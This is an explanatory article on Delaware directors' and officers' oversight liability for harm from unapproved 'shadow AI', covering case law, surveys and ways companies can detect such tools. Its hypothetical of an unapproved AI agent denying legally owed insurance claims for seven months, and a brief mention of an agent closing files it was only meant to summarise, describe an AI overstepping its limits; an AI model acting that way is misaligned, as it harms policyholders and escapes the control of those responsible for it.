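# Board oversight duties and personal liability for harm from AI that management never approved

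## Companies, boards and AI that nobody approved

Unapproved AI is an AI tool, feature or agent that people in an organisation use for a purpose nobody with authority over it has approved. Journalists and security firms usually call it shadow AI. *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools* (Hale, 2026) reports that two-thirds of workers use such tools. Much of this use does no visible harm, but some of it leaks confidential data or puts errors into decisions about people, and someone then has to pay for the harm.

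When AI that management never approved causes harm, the company usually pays. Whether its directors and executives must also pay personally is a separate legal question that depends largely on where the company is registered. Most large American public companies are registered in Delaware, whose law sets their directors' duties wherever the companies do business. Several other countries hold directors to a stricter standard of care, and some financial regulators make one named manager answerable for each area of a bank or insurer.

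### What directors and officers do

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, and under Delaware's *General Corporation Law* the board either manages the business itself or directs the people who do. In larger companies, the board directs others. Directors, many of whom have full-time jobs elsewhere, meet several times a year, approve long-term plans, and hire and dismiss the chief executive. Officers, such as the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the general counsel, run the company from day to day.

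A board therefore learns most of what it knows from reports that officers and staff prepare, and a director who relies on those reports in good faith has legal protection. Unapproved AI tends not to appear in these reports. *Why boards should be nervous about the rise of “shadow AI”*, an article from UNSW Sydney's business school, published in UNSW BusinessThink, attributes this more to structure than to neglect, because reporting lines follow approved systems and formal projects while staff try out AI in their daily work.

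### Paying the victims and repaying the company

When an employee harms someone in the course of work, the law generally holds the company liable. A customer whose data leaked sues the company, and a regulator fines it. The company's liability seldom depends on what any particular director knew.

Once a company has paid the people it harmed, it may have a claim that its directors or officers caused the loss by failing in their duties to the company. Any money recovered goes to the company, not to the people it harmed. Boards are reluctant to sue their own members, so the law allows shareholders, under certain conditions, to sue on the company's behalf. Lawyers call this a derivative suit, because the shareholders' right to sue derives from the company's. In a direct suit, shareholders claim for a loss of their own, such as a poor price for their shares.

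A victim suing the company has to show that it broke the law or a duty towards them. A shareholder who brings a derivative suit on the company's behalf has to show that a particular director or officer was at fault, and Delaware requires a high level of fault. A company can therefore easily owe millions for harm for which no individual is personally liable.

### Care, loyalty and the business judgment rule

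Directors and officers of a Delaware company owe it two main duties. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide and to read critically what management gives them. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders, not for themselves. It also covers obeying the law. According to *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language guide, a director may not cause the company to break the law for profit and must try in good faith to ensure that the company has policies for complying with the laws that govern its business.

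Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted on good information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company, even if the decision turned out badly. A plaintiff has to overcome that presumption, and carelessness is enough only if it amounts to gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. The reasoning is that shareholders want boards to take risks, and directors would take too few if they expected judges to second-guess every loss.

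In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Supreme Court of Delaware considered how far that protection extends. Jerome Van Gorkom was chairman and chief executive of Trans Union, a company that earned most of its money from leasing railcars. In September 1980 he privately proposed to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist, that Pritzker buy the company at $55 a share, when the shares traded at about $38. Nobody had worked out what the company was worth. Van Gorkom had chosen $55 because a buyer could borrow that much and repay most of the loan from Trans Union's cash flow within five years.

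Van Gorkom then called a board meeting for noon the next day without telling most of the directors why. He spoke for twenty minutes, and the chief financial officer said $55 was at the bottom of the fair price range. The merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study it, but the directors approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera, though neither he nor any other director had read it.

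Shareholders sued for the difference between $55 and what they thought their shares were worth. They did not allege fraud, bad faith or self-dealing, and the price was about 45% above the market. The court still held the directors liable because they had been grossly negligent in failing to inform themselves about the company's value or Van Gorkom's part in setting the price. Two of the five judges dissented, one arguing that the directors knew the business well and had made an informed choice. The defendants later settled for $23.5 million. Insurance covered $10 million, and Pritzker paid the rest, though the shareholders' claim did not require him to pay anything.

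### Exculpation, indemnification and insurance

The ruling alarmed boards at a time when directors' insurance was already becoming scarce and expensive. Delaware's legislature responded in 1986 by permitting exculpation clauses, which free directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. A company may put such a clause in its charter, the document that founds it. Vick's *Cooking Caremark* calls these clauses "ubiquitous". One would probably have spared the Trans Union directors from paying damages.

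For AI, the limits of exculpation matter more than the protection. Under the Delaware Code, no exculpation clause can excuse disloyalty, bad faith acts or omissions, a knowing violation of law, or a transaction that brought the director an improper personal benefit. In August 2022 Delaware extended exculpation to senior officers, but only for direct suits, so a careless officer can still be liable in a suit on the company's behalf even when a careless director is protected.

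| With an exculpation clause in the charter, who can owe damages? | Gross negligence, derivative suit | Gross negligence, direct suit | Disloyalty or bad faith, either suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | No | No | Yes |
| Officer | Yes | No | Yes |

Indemnification and insurance can also protect directors from having to pay personally. Indemnification is a company's undertaking to cover the legal costs, and in some suits the settlements or judgments, of directors and officers who acted in good faith. Directors' and officers' insurance, which the company normally buys, can pay when the company cannot or will not. According to Irvin, Tucker and colleagues in *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box*, directors usually rely on indemnification first and turn to insurance if, for example, the company is in financial distress.

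The business judgment rule protects decisions, but a board that did not know an AI tool was in use made no decision about it. At most large companies, the exculpation clause would block damages for carelessly failing to know about the tool. Shareholders who want damages from directors must therefore allege bad faith, usually under the duty of oversight, which requires directors to try in good faith to set up a reporting system and to act on what it shows.

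### Four ways AI arrives without approval

In the simplest case of unapproved AI use, an employee pastes work into a public chatbot. In the Australian state of Victoria, a child protection worker used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court about a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), found that the worker had entered names and details of the risk assessment (*Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*, 2024). The report that reached the court contained errors that played down the danger to the child, although they did not change the outcome, according to iTnews' *Vic case worker used ChatGPT to draft child protection report*. The employer was a government department with no shareholders, but OVIC held it responsible, as a company usually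 would be, because it had not taken reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and secure. OVIC also directed the department to block a range of generative AI tools.

Connecting an AI agent to company systems creates more exposure than using a chatbot in a browser, which receives only what someone pastes into it. An agent can take actions, such as sending messages or changing records, with whatever access its users give it. The closest real case involved one employee. In April 2026 Vercel (2026), a company that hosts websites, traced a break-in to Context.ai, the maker of an AI tool that the employee used. According to Context.ai's *Security Update*, the employee had apparently signed up for its AI office software with a Vercel account. An intruder who had broken into Context.ai seems to have taken a token, a digital key that lets one service into another, and used it to enter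 Vercel's Google Workspace, where the company keeps email and documents. The intruder caused the damage, not any decision by the AI, but one employee's sign-up was enough to make the break-in possible, even though Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai and had no contract with it.

Unapproved AI sometimes enters a company without any employee doing anything. A vendor adds an AI feature to software the company bought years earlier, and the feature arrives in a routine update, perhaps already switched on. Suppose a firm approved a customer-service system in 2022 to sort and store complaints, and an update now uses AI to draft the replies as well. The firm is then using AI on its customers, although its last review of the product involved none. This is easy to miss because the firm bought the product through the proper channels and it is already on the approved list.

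In the remaining form, management approves a model for one task and the model goes beyond it. The software may do this itself, as when an agent with permission to summarise files also has the access rights to close them, and closes them. People may also use the model in ways the approval did not cover. In March 2023 Samsung allowed engineers in its semiconductor division to use ChatGPT, and within 20 days, according to UNSW BusinessThink, the company had recorded three leaks. One engineer pasted in source code to fix a bug, another pasted in code for finding defective chips, and a third entered the transcript of a confidential meeting to get minutes. Samsung banned generative AI tools and later reopened access under tighter security guidelines. The engineers went beyond the approval, because permission to use a tool does not include permission to send it trade secrets. One could object that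 nobody had told them which data was off limits, but the lack of written limits counts more against the managers who gave the permission than against the engineers.

In a survey of 400 IT security decision-makers at British and American companies with more than 500 staff, 47% had seen AI tools expose sensitive data. Among organisations with a data incident, 77% said that a company-approved tool was involved (Mitchell, 2026, *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data*). BlackFog, the security company that commissioned the survey, has an interest in alarming its customers. The 77% also does not show that approved tools are riskier, since they may simply handle more of the company's data, and security staff can see them more easily. Still, the figure suggests that a list of approved tools is weak evidence that a company has its AI under control.

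### A hypothetical insurer

In a hypothetical case, an insurance company incorporated in Delaware has 20,000 employees. A claims team of 40 people connects an AI agent to the claims system to work through its backlog, without approval from anyone with authority over the system. For seven months, the agent denies claims that state law requires the insurer to pay. After the practice is discovered, the company pays $60 million in refunds to policyholders and penalties to regulators.

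Policyholders and regulators do not need to sue a director, because the insurer broke the law and must pay even if its head office had never heard of the agent. The company then loses $60 million, and a shareholder may bring a derivative suit asking its directors and officers to make good the loss. The 40 team members could not repay it, since each one's share would be $1.5 million.

If the executive in charge of claims is an officer, gross negligence is enough to make them liable in a derivative suit, whatever the charter provides. The directors are in a stronger position because they never decided to use the agent and, if the charter has the usual exculpation clause, they will not owe damages for carelessness alone. But the agent refused claims for seven months, so a board that meets quarterly would have met at least twice in that time, and paying valid claims is the core of an insurer's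 business. Whether the directors owe anything cannot be determined from the $60 million alone, because it depends on what arrangements they had made to hear about problems in claims handling, whether any warning reached them, and what they did about it.

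## The Delaware test for failures of oversight

Between 1963 and 2006, Delaware's courts settled what directors owe a company when its employees break the law without the board's knowledge. The resulting duty of oversight centres on the reporting system, the regular arrangements by which information about a risk reaches the board. Directors owe damages only for bad faith, which means knowingly failing to do their duty rather than doing it badly. None of the cases that shaped the test involved AI, but their facts can resemble harm from AI that management never approved, because in each case employees far below the board broke the law and the company paid for it.

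### From Graham to Caremark

Allis-Chalmers, an equipment manufacturer with more than 30,000 employees, left decisions to the lowest possible level of management, according to Quimbee's case summary of *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers Manufacturing Co*. Its directors reviewed budgets once a year and did not set the prices of individual products. After four employees below the board pleaded guilty to antitrust charges over price-fixing, shareholders sued the directors. They argued that the board should have had a system to catch such schemes, especially since the Federal Trade Commission had issued two decrees against the company in 1937 over earlier antitrust problems.

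In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), Delaware's Supreme Court sided with the directors. It held that directors may trust their subordinates, and have no duty to run a "corporate system of espionage", until something gives them cause for suspicion. The 1937 decrees gave these directors no such cause, because at the time they either held junior posts or had no connection with the company. The ruling suited large companies that delegate, but it also gave directors a reason not to look, since learning of a problem could create a duty to investigate.

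William Allen, who headed the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's trial court for company disputes, closed most of that gap in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Caremark treated patients outside hospitals, and much of its income came from Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes. Federal law forbade paying anyone to refer patients covered by those programmes. Caremark had consulting and research contracts with doctors, some of whom also prescribed its products, and a 1994 indictment alleged that one Minneapolis doctor received more than $1.1 million to distribute a growth hormone. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all, and shareholders wanted the directors to repay the loss.

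Allen distinguished losses that follow from a board's decision from losses that follow because the board never considered the matter. The business judgment rule protects decisions, but harm from unapproved AI nearly always comes from something the board never considered. For such cases, Allen read *Graham* narrowly to mean that directors with no reason to suspect deception may assume employees are honest, but must still make sure that information about legal compliance will reach them in the ordinary course of business.

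He thought the Supreme Court would agree because its rulings since the 1980s, including *Van Gorkom*, had taken the board's role more seriously, and because a board cannot supervise a company without timely information. He also noted that federal sentencing guidelines adopted in 1991 had raised fines for corporate crime and offered reductions to companies with compliance programmes, which any director acting in good faith would take into account.

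Allen described a modest duty, under which the board decides how detailed its reporting system should be. He accepted that no system would catch everything, and said that only a sustained or systematic failure, such as making no attempt to set up a system, would show a lack of good faith. He defended this high bar by arguing that a lower one would discourage able people from serving as directors.

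Caremark's directors met the standard easily. The company had a lawyer-reviewed guide that banned payments for referrals, an internal audit plan and a confidential ethics hotline. Its outside auditor had reported no material weakness in its controls. Allen was reviewing a settlement rather than conducting a trial, and he approved it because the claims were so weak. The directors paid nothing, the company agreed to set up a new compliance committee, and the shareholders' lawyers received $869,000 in fees and expenses.

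### Two branches, both requiring bad faith

Ten years later, the state's highest court adopted Allen's standard in the Delaware Supreme Court's *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and set out two ways in which directors can breach the duty:

- In the no-system branch, the directors made no effort to put any reporting system or controls in place.
- In the ignored-warnings branch, they had a system but consciously failed to oversee it, and so cut themselves off from learning about problems.

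Under the part of the test that covers ignored warnings, plaintiffs usually point to a red flag, a warning so clear that ignoring it suggests a director chose not to act.

Under either branch, the directors must have known that they were not doing their duty. The court took its idea of bad faith from its ruling earlier that year about the Walt Disney Company, which gave as one example a director who knows of a duty to act and deliberately does not. The court considered this worse than gross negligence and different in kind. A director who behaves this way cannot honestly believe that they are serving the company, so the court classed the breach as one of loyalty, not care.

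This classification makes the claim harder to win but also more dangerous for directors, because an exculpation clause covers carelessness but not disloyalty.

*Stone* shows how bad oversight can be without amounting to bad faith. AmSouth, a bank with about 600 branches, had provided accounts for a Ponzi scheme whose organisers pleaded guilty to money laundering. At least one employee suspected something illegal, but the bank did not file the required reports on time. It paid $50 million in fines and penalties, and federal regulators concluded that the board and management had not adequately overseen its anti-money-laundering programme.

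The directors still won because they had set up a compliance system, even though it failed to bring the problem to them. The bank had an officer responsible for complying with the reporting law, a compliance department of nineteen people, annual presentations to the board and quarterly oversight by a board committee. The shareholders also conceded that no red flag had reached the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court said the shareholders were trying to equate "a bad outcome with bad faith".

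Directors rarely write down that they intend to neglect a duty, so judges have to infer the intent. Shapira (2024), in *Conceptualizing Caremark*, argues that judges rely on outward signs. For the no-system branch, they ask how central the neglected risk was to the company. For the ignored-warnings branch, they ask how clear the warnings were and how closely the warnings matched the harm that followed.

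### Breaking the law and taking a risk

The duty of oversight covers a company's compliance with the law, and courts have mostly refused to extend it to business risk. In the Citigroup case of 2009, shareholders blamed the bank's directors for missing the danger of its subprime mortgage exposure. The court dismissed the oversight claim, reasoning that liability for failing to monitor business risk would undermine the business judgment rule, because after almost any large loss it seems that somebody should have watched the risk more closely.

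Boards at the other extreme approve the lawbreaking. Lawyers call the resulting suits Massey claims, after a 2011 ruling about Massey Energy, a coal company that had lost 29 miners in an explosion the year before. A board may not adopt or endorse a plan to profit by skirting regulations, even if the fines would cost less than compliance. According to Shapira, courts look at how clear the legal obligation was and how widespread the violations were, because large companies often take positions that a regulator might dispute. Massey claims do not strictly allege failures of oversight, since the directors know about the violations. A board would face a Massey claim if it learned that an unapproved AI agent was saving money by refusing valid claims and let it continue for that reason.

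The Delaware Court of Chancery still applies this test strictly, as *Marchner v. Riley* (2026) shows. B. Riley Financial, an investment bank, invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the buyout of Franchise Group, an operator of retail chains. Months later, a federal case over fraud at an outside fund manager implicated the head of Franchise Group, which eventually went bankrupt. B. Riley wrote off about $490 million, and a shareholder accused its directors of ignoring red flags.

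The court dismissed the suit, partly because the supposed red flags were weak financial forecasts, downgrades of Franchise Group's debt and risky collateral, which were all ordinary business risks. The shareholder also relied on what the directors should have known, but the court required facts showing what they did know. When evidence of actual fraud appeared, the board brought in two law firms in succession to investigate. In any case, the fraud happened at another company, whose compliance B. Riley's directors had no duty to monitor.

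That last point gives directors less protection from liability for vendors' AI than it may seem to. An insurer's board need not monitor whether its software supplier obeys the law. But if the supplier switches on a feature that refuses valid claims, the insurer itself breaks insurance law, and the board's oversight of the insurer's compliance is then at issue.

Crimes by outsiders are closer to business risk. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), shareholders sued the directors of SolarWinds, whose software many companies and government agencies use to manage their computer networks. According to the complaint, Russian hackers hid malicious code in its updates. The attack, discovered in December 2020, affected up to 18,000 customers, and the share price fell by almost 40%. In the 26 months before the discovery, the full board had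 not discussed cybersecurity. A board committee had heard one briefing, in February 2019, and the follow-up tentatively scheduled in its slides never took place.

The court dismissed the claim for three reasons. The shareholders had not credibly alleged that SolarWinds itself broke the law, the company had at least a minimal reporting system, and the directors had not ignored warnings clear enough to imply bad faith. The judge wrote that, without a statutory or regulatory obligation, deciding how much to spend on stopping criminals is a matter of business risk. But he described cybersecurity as mission-critical for online service providers and left open whether the duty of oversight might extend to it. Delaware's Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in 2023.

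On this reasoning, directors would probably not be liable if an intruder got in through an employee's unapproved AI tool, as happened at Vercel, and the company itself had broken no law. But a company that leaks personal data may well have broken a privacy or security law, and its directors could not then treat the loss as only a business risk.

### Officers

Until 2023, it was unsettled whether officers also owed a duty of oversight. In January of that year, the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss a claim against McDonald's former head of human resources, whom shareholders accused of ignoring signs of sexual harassment. An officer's duty is narrower than a director's because it generally covers only the officer's own area. Weinstein, Richter and Epstein's *2024 Caremark Developments*, a law firm's review of the cases, describes it as essentially a duty to report red flags up the chain.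 For example, a head of claims has to report signs that the claims department is breaking the law, and might also have to report an especially egregious warning about another department.

Later in 2023, the court ruled that officers, like directors, are liable for failures of oversight only if they acted in bad faith, so carelessness is not enough. Segway, the maker of personal transporters, had sued its former president for ignoring falling sales, lost customers and discrepancies in its accounts. It argued that the ordinary requirements for a claim against a director did not apply to officers. The court dismissed the claim because the alleged warnings concerned the company's finances and not illegality.

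No exculpation clause can cover an officer's breach of the duty of oversight, because the breach requires bad faith. Officers, unlike directors, also remain liable for gross negligence in a derivative suit. A shareholder could therefore sue the same executive on two grounds, alleging that they knowingly ignored a warning or, alternatively, that they were grossly negligent in running their department. The second claim does not require proof of bad faith. *Segway* does not settle whether a court would accept it if the only complaint were poor monitoring, since the judge might treat it as an oversight claim.

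These claims sometimes survive. In January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026), the Court of Chancery let an oversight suit over sexual misconduct proceed against a company's directors and chief executive.

### The test as four questions

Put in order, the rulings give a court four questions to ask about harm from unapproved AI:

1. Did the company break a law? If it only lost money, the oversight claim will usually fail at once.
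2. Was the risk mission-critical? If it was, a judge will more readily infer bad faith from neglect.
3. Did the board try to set up a reporting system that covered the risk? If it made no attempt, the no-system branch applies.
4. What did the board know, and what did it do? If the directors knew of a red flag and chose not to act, the ignored-warnings branch applies.

The insurer whose agent denied valid claims for seven months broke the law, because state law required it to pay them. This is true even though software made the decisions and nobody with authority had approved the software. If the agent had instead overpaid claims by $60 million, the company would have lost just as much money, but shareholders would have had almost no oversight claim.

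A mission-critical risk is a legal or safety risk so central to a company's business that courts expect the board itself to monitor it. The phrase became standard after a 2019 ruling on food safety at Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. The category has grown since then, and Weinstein and colleagues note that in the McDonald's case the court applied the duty even to key compliance risks that are not mission-critical. Directors can therefore be liable for failing to oversee other risks, but the label still matters because directors find it harder to explain why they had no reports on something their company needed to operate lawfully.

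In the insurer's case, much depends on how broadly a judge describes the risk. Shareholders would say the risk was unlawful refusal of claims, and that paying valid claims is an insurer's basic purpose. The directors would say it was a single tool used by 40 people in a company of 20,000. They could cite a 2024 ruling on Walgreens, whose pharmacy software dispensed a full box of five insulin pens even when a patient needed fewer, and which then overbilled for them. The court thought billing for one product was well below a board's usual concerns, although Walgreens had agreed to pay $209.2 million to settle. The shareholders' description seems better, because the insurer's duty to pay applies to its whole business, not just one product. But the directors' argument has some force, since no board can follow the work of every team.

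The insurer's directors are likely to be safe under the no-system branch if a committee regularly received reports on whether the company was handling claims lawfully, even if those reports never mentioned the agent. In *Marchner*, an active audit committee and outside advisers were enough to defeat that branch, and the court gave no weight to the argument that the controls had weaknesses. The directors would be in a worse position if the committees had reviewed only the insurer's accounts and investments, because they would have to explain why they thought they could do without information about claims handling.

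In *Caremark*, Allen wrote of directors who "knew or should have known" of violations, but *Marchner* rules out liability for violations they merely should have known about. Directors who know nothing because they never tried to find out can still be liable under the no-system branch.

Shareholders would also have to show that the directors' failure caused the loss, although Allen noted that the burden of proof on this point might fall on the directors. Suppose the $60 million built up evenly, at about $8.6 million a month, and that proper reports would have led the board to discover and stop the problem after three months. Better oversight could then have prevented the last four months of losses, worth about $34 million. It is uncertain how a court would calculate the damages, since Shapira lists both causation and damages among the questions that Delaware has not yet answered.

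### Changing the facts

If the insurer's board never discussed AI, that alone would probably not make the directors liable. SolarWinds' full board went more than two years without discussing the risk most important to its customers, and its directors still won. The law that the insurer broke concerns claims rather than AI, so reports on claims handling would meet the duty even without any discussion of AI. A board that neither received such reports nor discussed AI would be in real difficulty. Publicity about a risk makes it harder for directors to say they left it off the agenda by accident, but shareholders would still need evidence that the directors knew they were neglecting it.

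If the board had banned AI and done nothing else, the directors could assume under *Graham*, which Allen narrowed but did not reject, that employees would follow the ban until something suggested otherwise. But the ban would not tell the board whether employees were complying. Caremark also had a written prohibition, and its directors' defence rested on much more, including audits, a hotline and approval of contracts by regional officers. The ban might even help the shareholders by showing that the directors had recognised the danger. The directors would still be fairly safe if they received regular reports on claims handling. Without such reports, they would have forbidden a risk they recognised but made no arrangement to learn whether it had happened.

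Finally, suppose that the board received summaries of customer complaints every quarter. A claim that it had no reporting system would probably fail, so the case would depend on what the summaries contained. A rise in complaints about slow service would be a business problem. But if the summaries showed that refusals in one region had tripled and that the state regulator had asked why, the directors would have notice of possible illegality, even if neither they nor the people who wrote the summaries knew that an AI agent was responsible. In *Walgreens*, the court held that knowing about illegality in one part of a large business does not put directors on notice of a different problem elsewhere. A summary covering a different line of insurance might therefore not give them notice.

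Directors who received such a warning would not have to respond quickly or well. Walgreens' board heard about the insulin pens in January 2017, but the company did not reprogram the software until April 2018. The court found no bad faith, because a committee had met six times in 2017 to hear about the investigation and the company's response, and the company eventually fixed the problem. The insurer's directors would probably escape liability if they had asked management to explain the refusals and accepted a plausible but wrong answer, but they might not if they had read the regulator's question and done nothing about it.

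The head of claims would have a weaker defense on the same facts, because complaints about claims fall within that officer's area and the officer would probably see the warning earlier and in more detail than the board. An officer who understood what the refusals meant and told nobody would have acted in bad faith. If the officer never looked at the figures, the shareholders could still try to prove gross negligence.

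### Whether AI changes the test

As of 14 May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee AI (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). Commentators therefore argue from cases about other risks and disagree about how far those cases apply to AI.

Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, argues in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI changes what counts as proof but not the legal standard. Companies now use AI to do the monitoring itself, such as screening payments for fraud or sorting internal complaints. In his account, directors who rely on such a system do not have to understand how the model works, but they must make a good-faith effort to see that someone tests it, reviews it periodically and can pass problems upward. If the system misses something,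 the directors have not ignored a warning, because none reached them. Judges would look instead for records of what the board asked about the system and how it responded to the answers.

The more original part of Matera's argument concerns warnings that the monitoring has stopped working. If the number of alerts drops sharply, or whistleblowers and regulators keep finding problems that the system misses, the directors have reason to doubt the system, and continuing to rely on it could support an inference of bad faith. Matera says this is consistent with *Stone*, which he describes as decided on a failure to respond to repeated violations. That is a poor account of the case, because the shareholders conceded that the directors had seen no red flags, and the directors won. His point is still a reasonable extension of the ignored-warnings branch, because the Delaware Supreme Court defined that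 branch in terms of failing to oversee the reporting system.

Shapira reads the case law more broadly. He argues that courts have become more willing to fault directors for what they did not know, and to give shareholders access to the internal documents that might prove it. He thinks the no-system branch exists mainly to stop wilful blindness, since directors have strong incentives to stay ignorant of how profits are made. On this view, a board that avoided asking about AI because it liked the savings would be a natural target. Robert Bird and Julie Manning Magid also argued in 2023 that a little-noticed change in the cases had altered how the doctrine works.

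The recent rulings in *Walgreens*, *Segway* and *Marchner* favour a narrower reading that ties liability to evidence of illegality. In *Walgreens*, the judge warned that routine oversight suits weaken the business judgment rule and drain money from the companies they are supposed to help. Weinstein and colleagues are less sure that the courts have changed course, because the facts in the dismissed cases they reviewed were not extreme. Claims over drug safety at Teligent, for example, survived a motion to dismiss in September 2025. Academics are also still debating where the limits should lie, as in Claire Hill's "What Should Caremark Encompass?", a January 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

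Matera is probably right about the standard. *Stone* binds the Court of Chancery, and nothing in the later rulings suggests that a different technology would remove the need to prove bad faith. The harder disagreement is about what counts as a red flag, which matters in practice when employees use unapproved AI. Suppose a board learns from a staff survey that half the AI tools in use are missing from the company's official list. On Matera's reasoning, the directors now know that their monitoring does not work, and a decision to do nothing could count against them. Under the narrower reading in *Marchner*, a red flag has to point to a breach of the law, and using an unlisted tool is usually not one. The directors would then be exposed to liability only if they also had some sign that the tools were being used unlawfully.

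## Finding the AI that nobody approved

Nobody can tell a board about unapproved AI until someone in the company finds it, and few companies look. UNSW BusinessThink cites IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, in which 63% of breached organisations had no policy for governing AI. Only 34% of those with a policy audited for unapproved tools, or about one in eight of all the breached organisations.

### How common it is

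In 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn surveyed 31,000 people and found that 78% of those who used AI brought their own tools to work. People still quote this figure, but it is two years old and describes AI users, not all workers. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), 75% of the knowledge workers in the survey used AI at work, so about 59% of all the knowledge workers surveyed brought their own tools.

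The strongest recent evidence is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, from the University of Melbourne and KPMG. KPMG sells advice on AI, but the university's researchers led the design, data collection and analysis, according to the report. Between November 2024 and January 2025 they surveyed representative online panels in 47 countries, including more than 32,000 workers. Among employees who used AI, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. When asked how often they had used AI "in ways that contravene policies or guidelines", 44% gave an answer other than "never", and 31% said sometimes or more often. These answers only partly measure unapproved use, because an employee whose company has no AI policy can use an unapproved tool without contravening one.

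Companies paid for most of the other large surveys, and several of those companies sell products that promise to solve the problem. Microsoft describes its survey in *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*. MarketingProfs covers one by the security news site Cybernews, Help Net Security covers Lenovo's in *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*, and IT Brief New Zealand covers BlackFog's in *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026). *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) and *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) cover PagerDuty's.

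| Who paid, and when | Sample | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernews, August 2025 | 1,003 US workers | Use AI tools for work that the employer has not approved | 59% |
| Microsoft, October 2025 | 2,003 UK employees | Have ever used unapproved consumer AI tools at work | 71% |
| Microsoft, same survey | Same | Use them every week | 51% |
| Lenovo, December 2025 to January 2026 | 6,000 full-time staff at large employers in 12 countries | Use AI outside the IT department's control | 20–33% |
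| BlackFog, published January 2026 | 2,000 UK and US staff at larger organisations | Use AI tools the employer has not sanctioned | 49% |
| PagerDuty, published June 2026 | 1,250 office professionals at companies with revenue of $500 million or more | Admit secretly using banned AI tools | About 66% |

The results vary so widely partly because the surveys asked different questions. Microsoft's 71% includes anyone who tried a chatbot at work once, while Lenovo's figure depends on whether the IT department has control. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, October 2026) reported that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. The rate may be lower among government professionals in the United States and elsewhere, for whom *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) gives 27%. At the hypothetical insurer with 20,000 employees, even the bottom of Lenovo's range would mean 4,000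 people.

In the Cybernews survey, 57% said their direct manager knew about their unapproved tools and supported their use. That support does not count as approval if the manager has no authority over the data or systems involved. The Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports that 93% of executives and senior managers used such tools themselves. An officer who does so would struggle to claim that they had never considered that their staff might too.

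### What people do not tell surveys

The Melbourne researchers warn that their figures may understate misuse, because people like to look good even in anonymous surveys. In the same survey, 56% of AI users had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to, so their answers could make an estimate of unapproved use too high or too low.

Survey wording can hide the people a company most needs to find. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a study of eleven teams in a software organisation, asked staff about the company's AI policy and offered the answer "Yes, and follows it". Staff who knew the policy but ignored it had no matching answer.

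People also misremember how they use AI. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), participants described their AI use and then donated their chat records, and only 12 of 52 had correctly named their most frequent kind of use. The study covered personal questions, not work, but there is little reason to expect office workers to remember their habits much better. The Melbourne survey also covered only intentional use, so it could not detect AI that a vendor had added to existing software without the user noticing.

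Vendors' surveys are also weak because the company that pays chooses which questions to ask and which answers to publicise. Microsoft's release quotes its UK chief executive saying that only "enterprise-grade AI", which Microsoft sells, meets workers' needs safely. This doesn't make the figures false, but they measure how many people use unapproved tools and give almost no information about the resulting harm, which a company can learn only by searching its own systems.

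### Where to look

Network logs record which outside services the company's computers contact, so a security team can search them for the addresses of AI providers. The logs miss phones on mobile data and computers at home. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, three participants said they used AI on a personal laptop to stay out of trouble. Logs may also not distinguish a personal account from a company account on the same website. According to *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), personal accounts and AI features inside business software both reduce a company's view of what staff are doing.

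Expense records show the AI subscriptions that staff charge to the company. They miss free tools, which most AI users at work rely on, and subscriptions that employees pay for themselves. A charge may also appear under the name of a parent company or payment service that nobody recognises.

A company can list the browser extensions that staff have installed on computers it manages. Some of these extensions can read every page the user opens. The list leaves out personal browsers, and an extension's name may not show that it sends text to an AI model.

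AI agents need credentials, such as digital keys, to reach the systems they work on. A security team can scan code, configuration files and computers for keys in the formats that AI providers issue, and *Detecting Shadow AI* offers an open detector for unapproved agents on company machines. But these scans will probably miss an agent that runs on a vendor's servers or works through an employee's own login. When an agent uses an employee's login, the records list everything it does under the employee's name.

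A review of vendor contracts is the best way to find AI that arrives in a software update. The company asks each supplier which features use AI, when they were switched on and whether customers can turn them off. It can also require suppliers to give notice of new AI features. The review depends on honest answers and cannot cover suppliers that have no contract with the company. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* argues that the Vercel break-in exploited a similar gap, in the definition of a vendor rather than in software purchasing.

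### The Vercel break-in and sign-on grants

Many websites let people sign in with a Google or Microsoft account. When the user clicks to allow access, Google or Microsoft gives the website a token like the one that let the intruder into Vercel. An administrator can list these grants across the company, and that list is one of the most useful places to look for unapproved AI.

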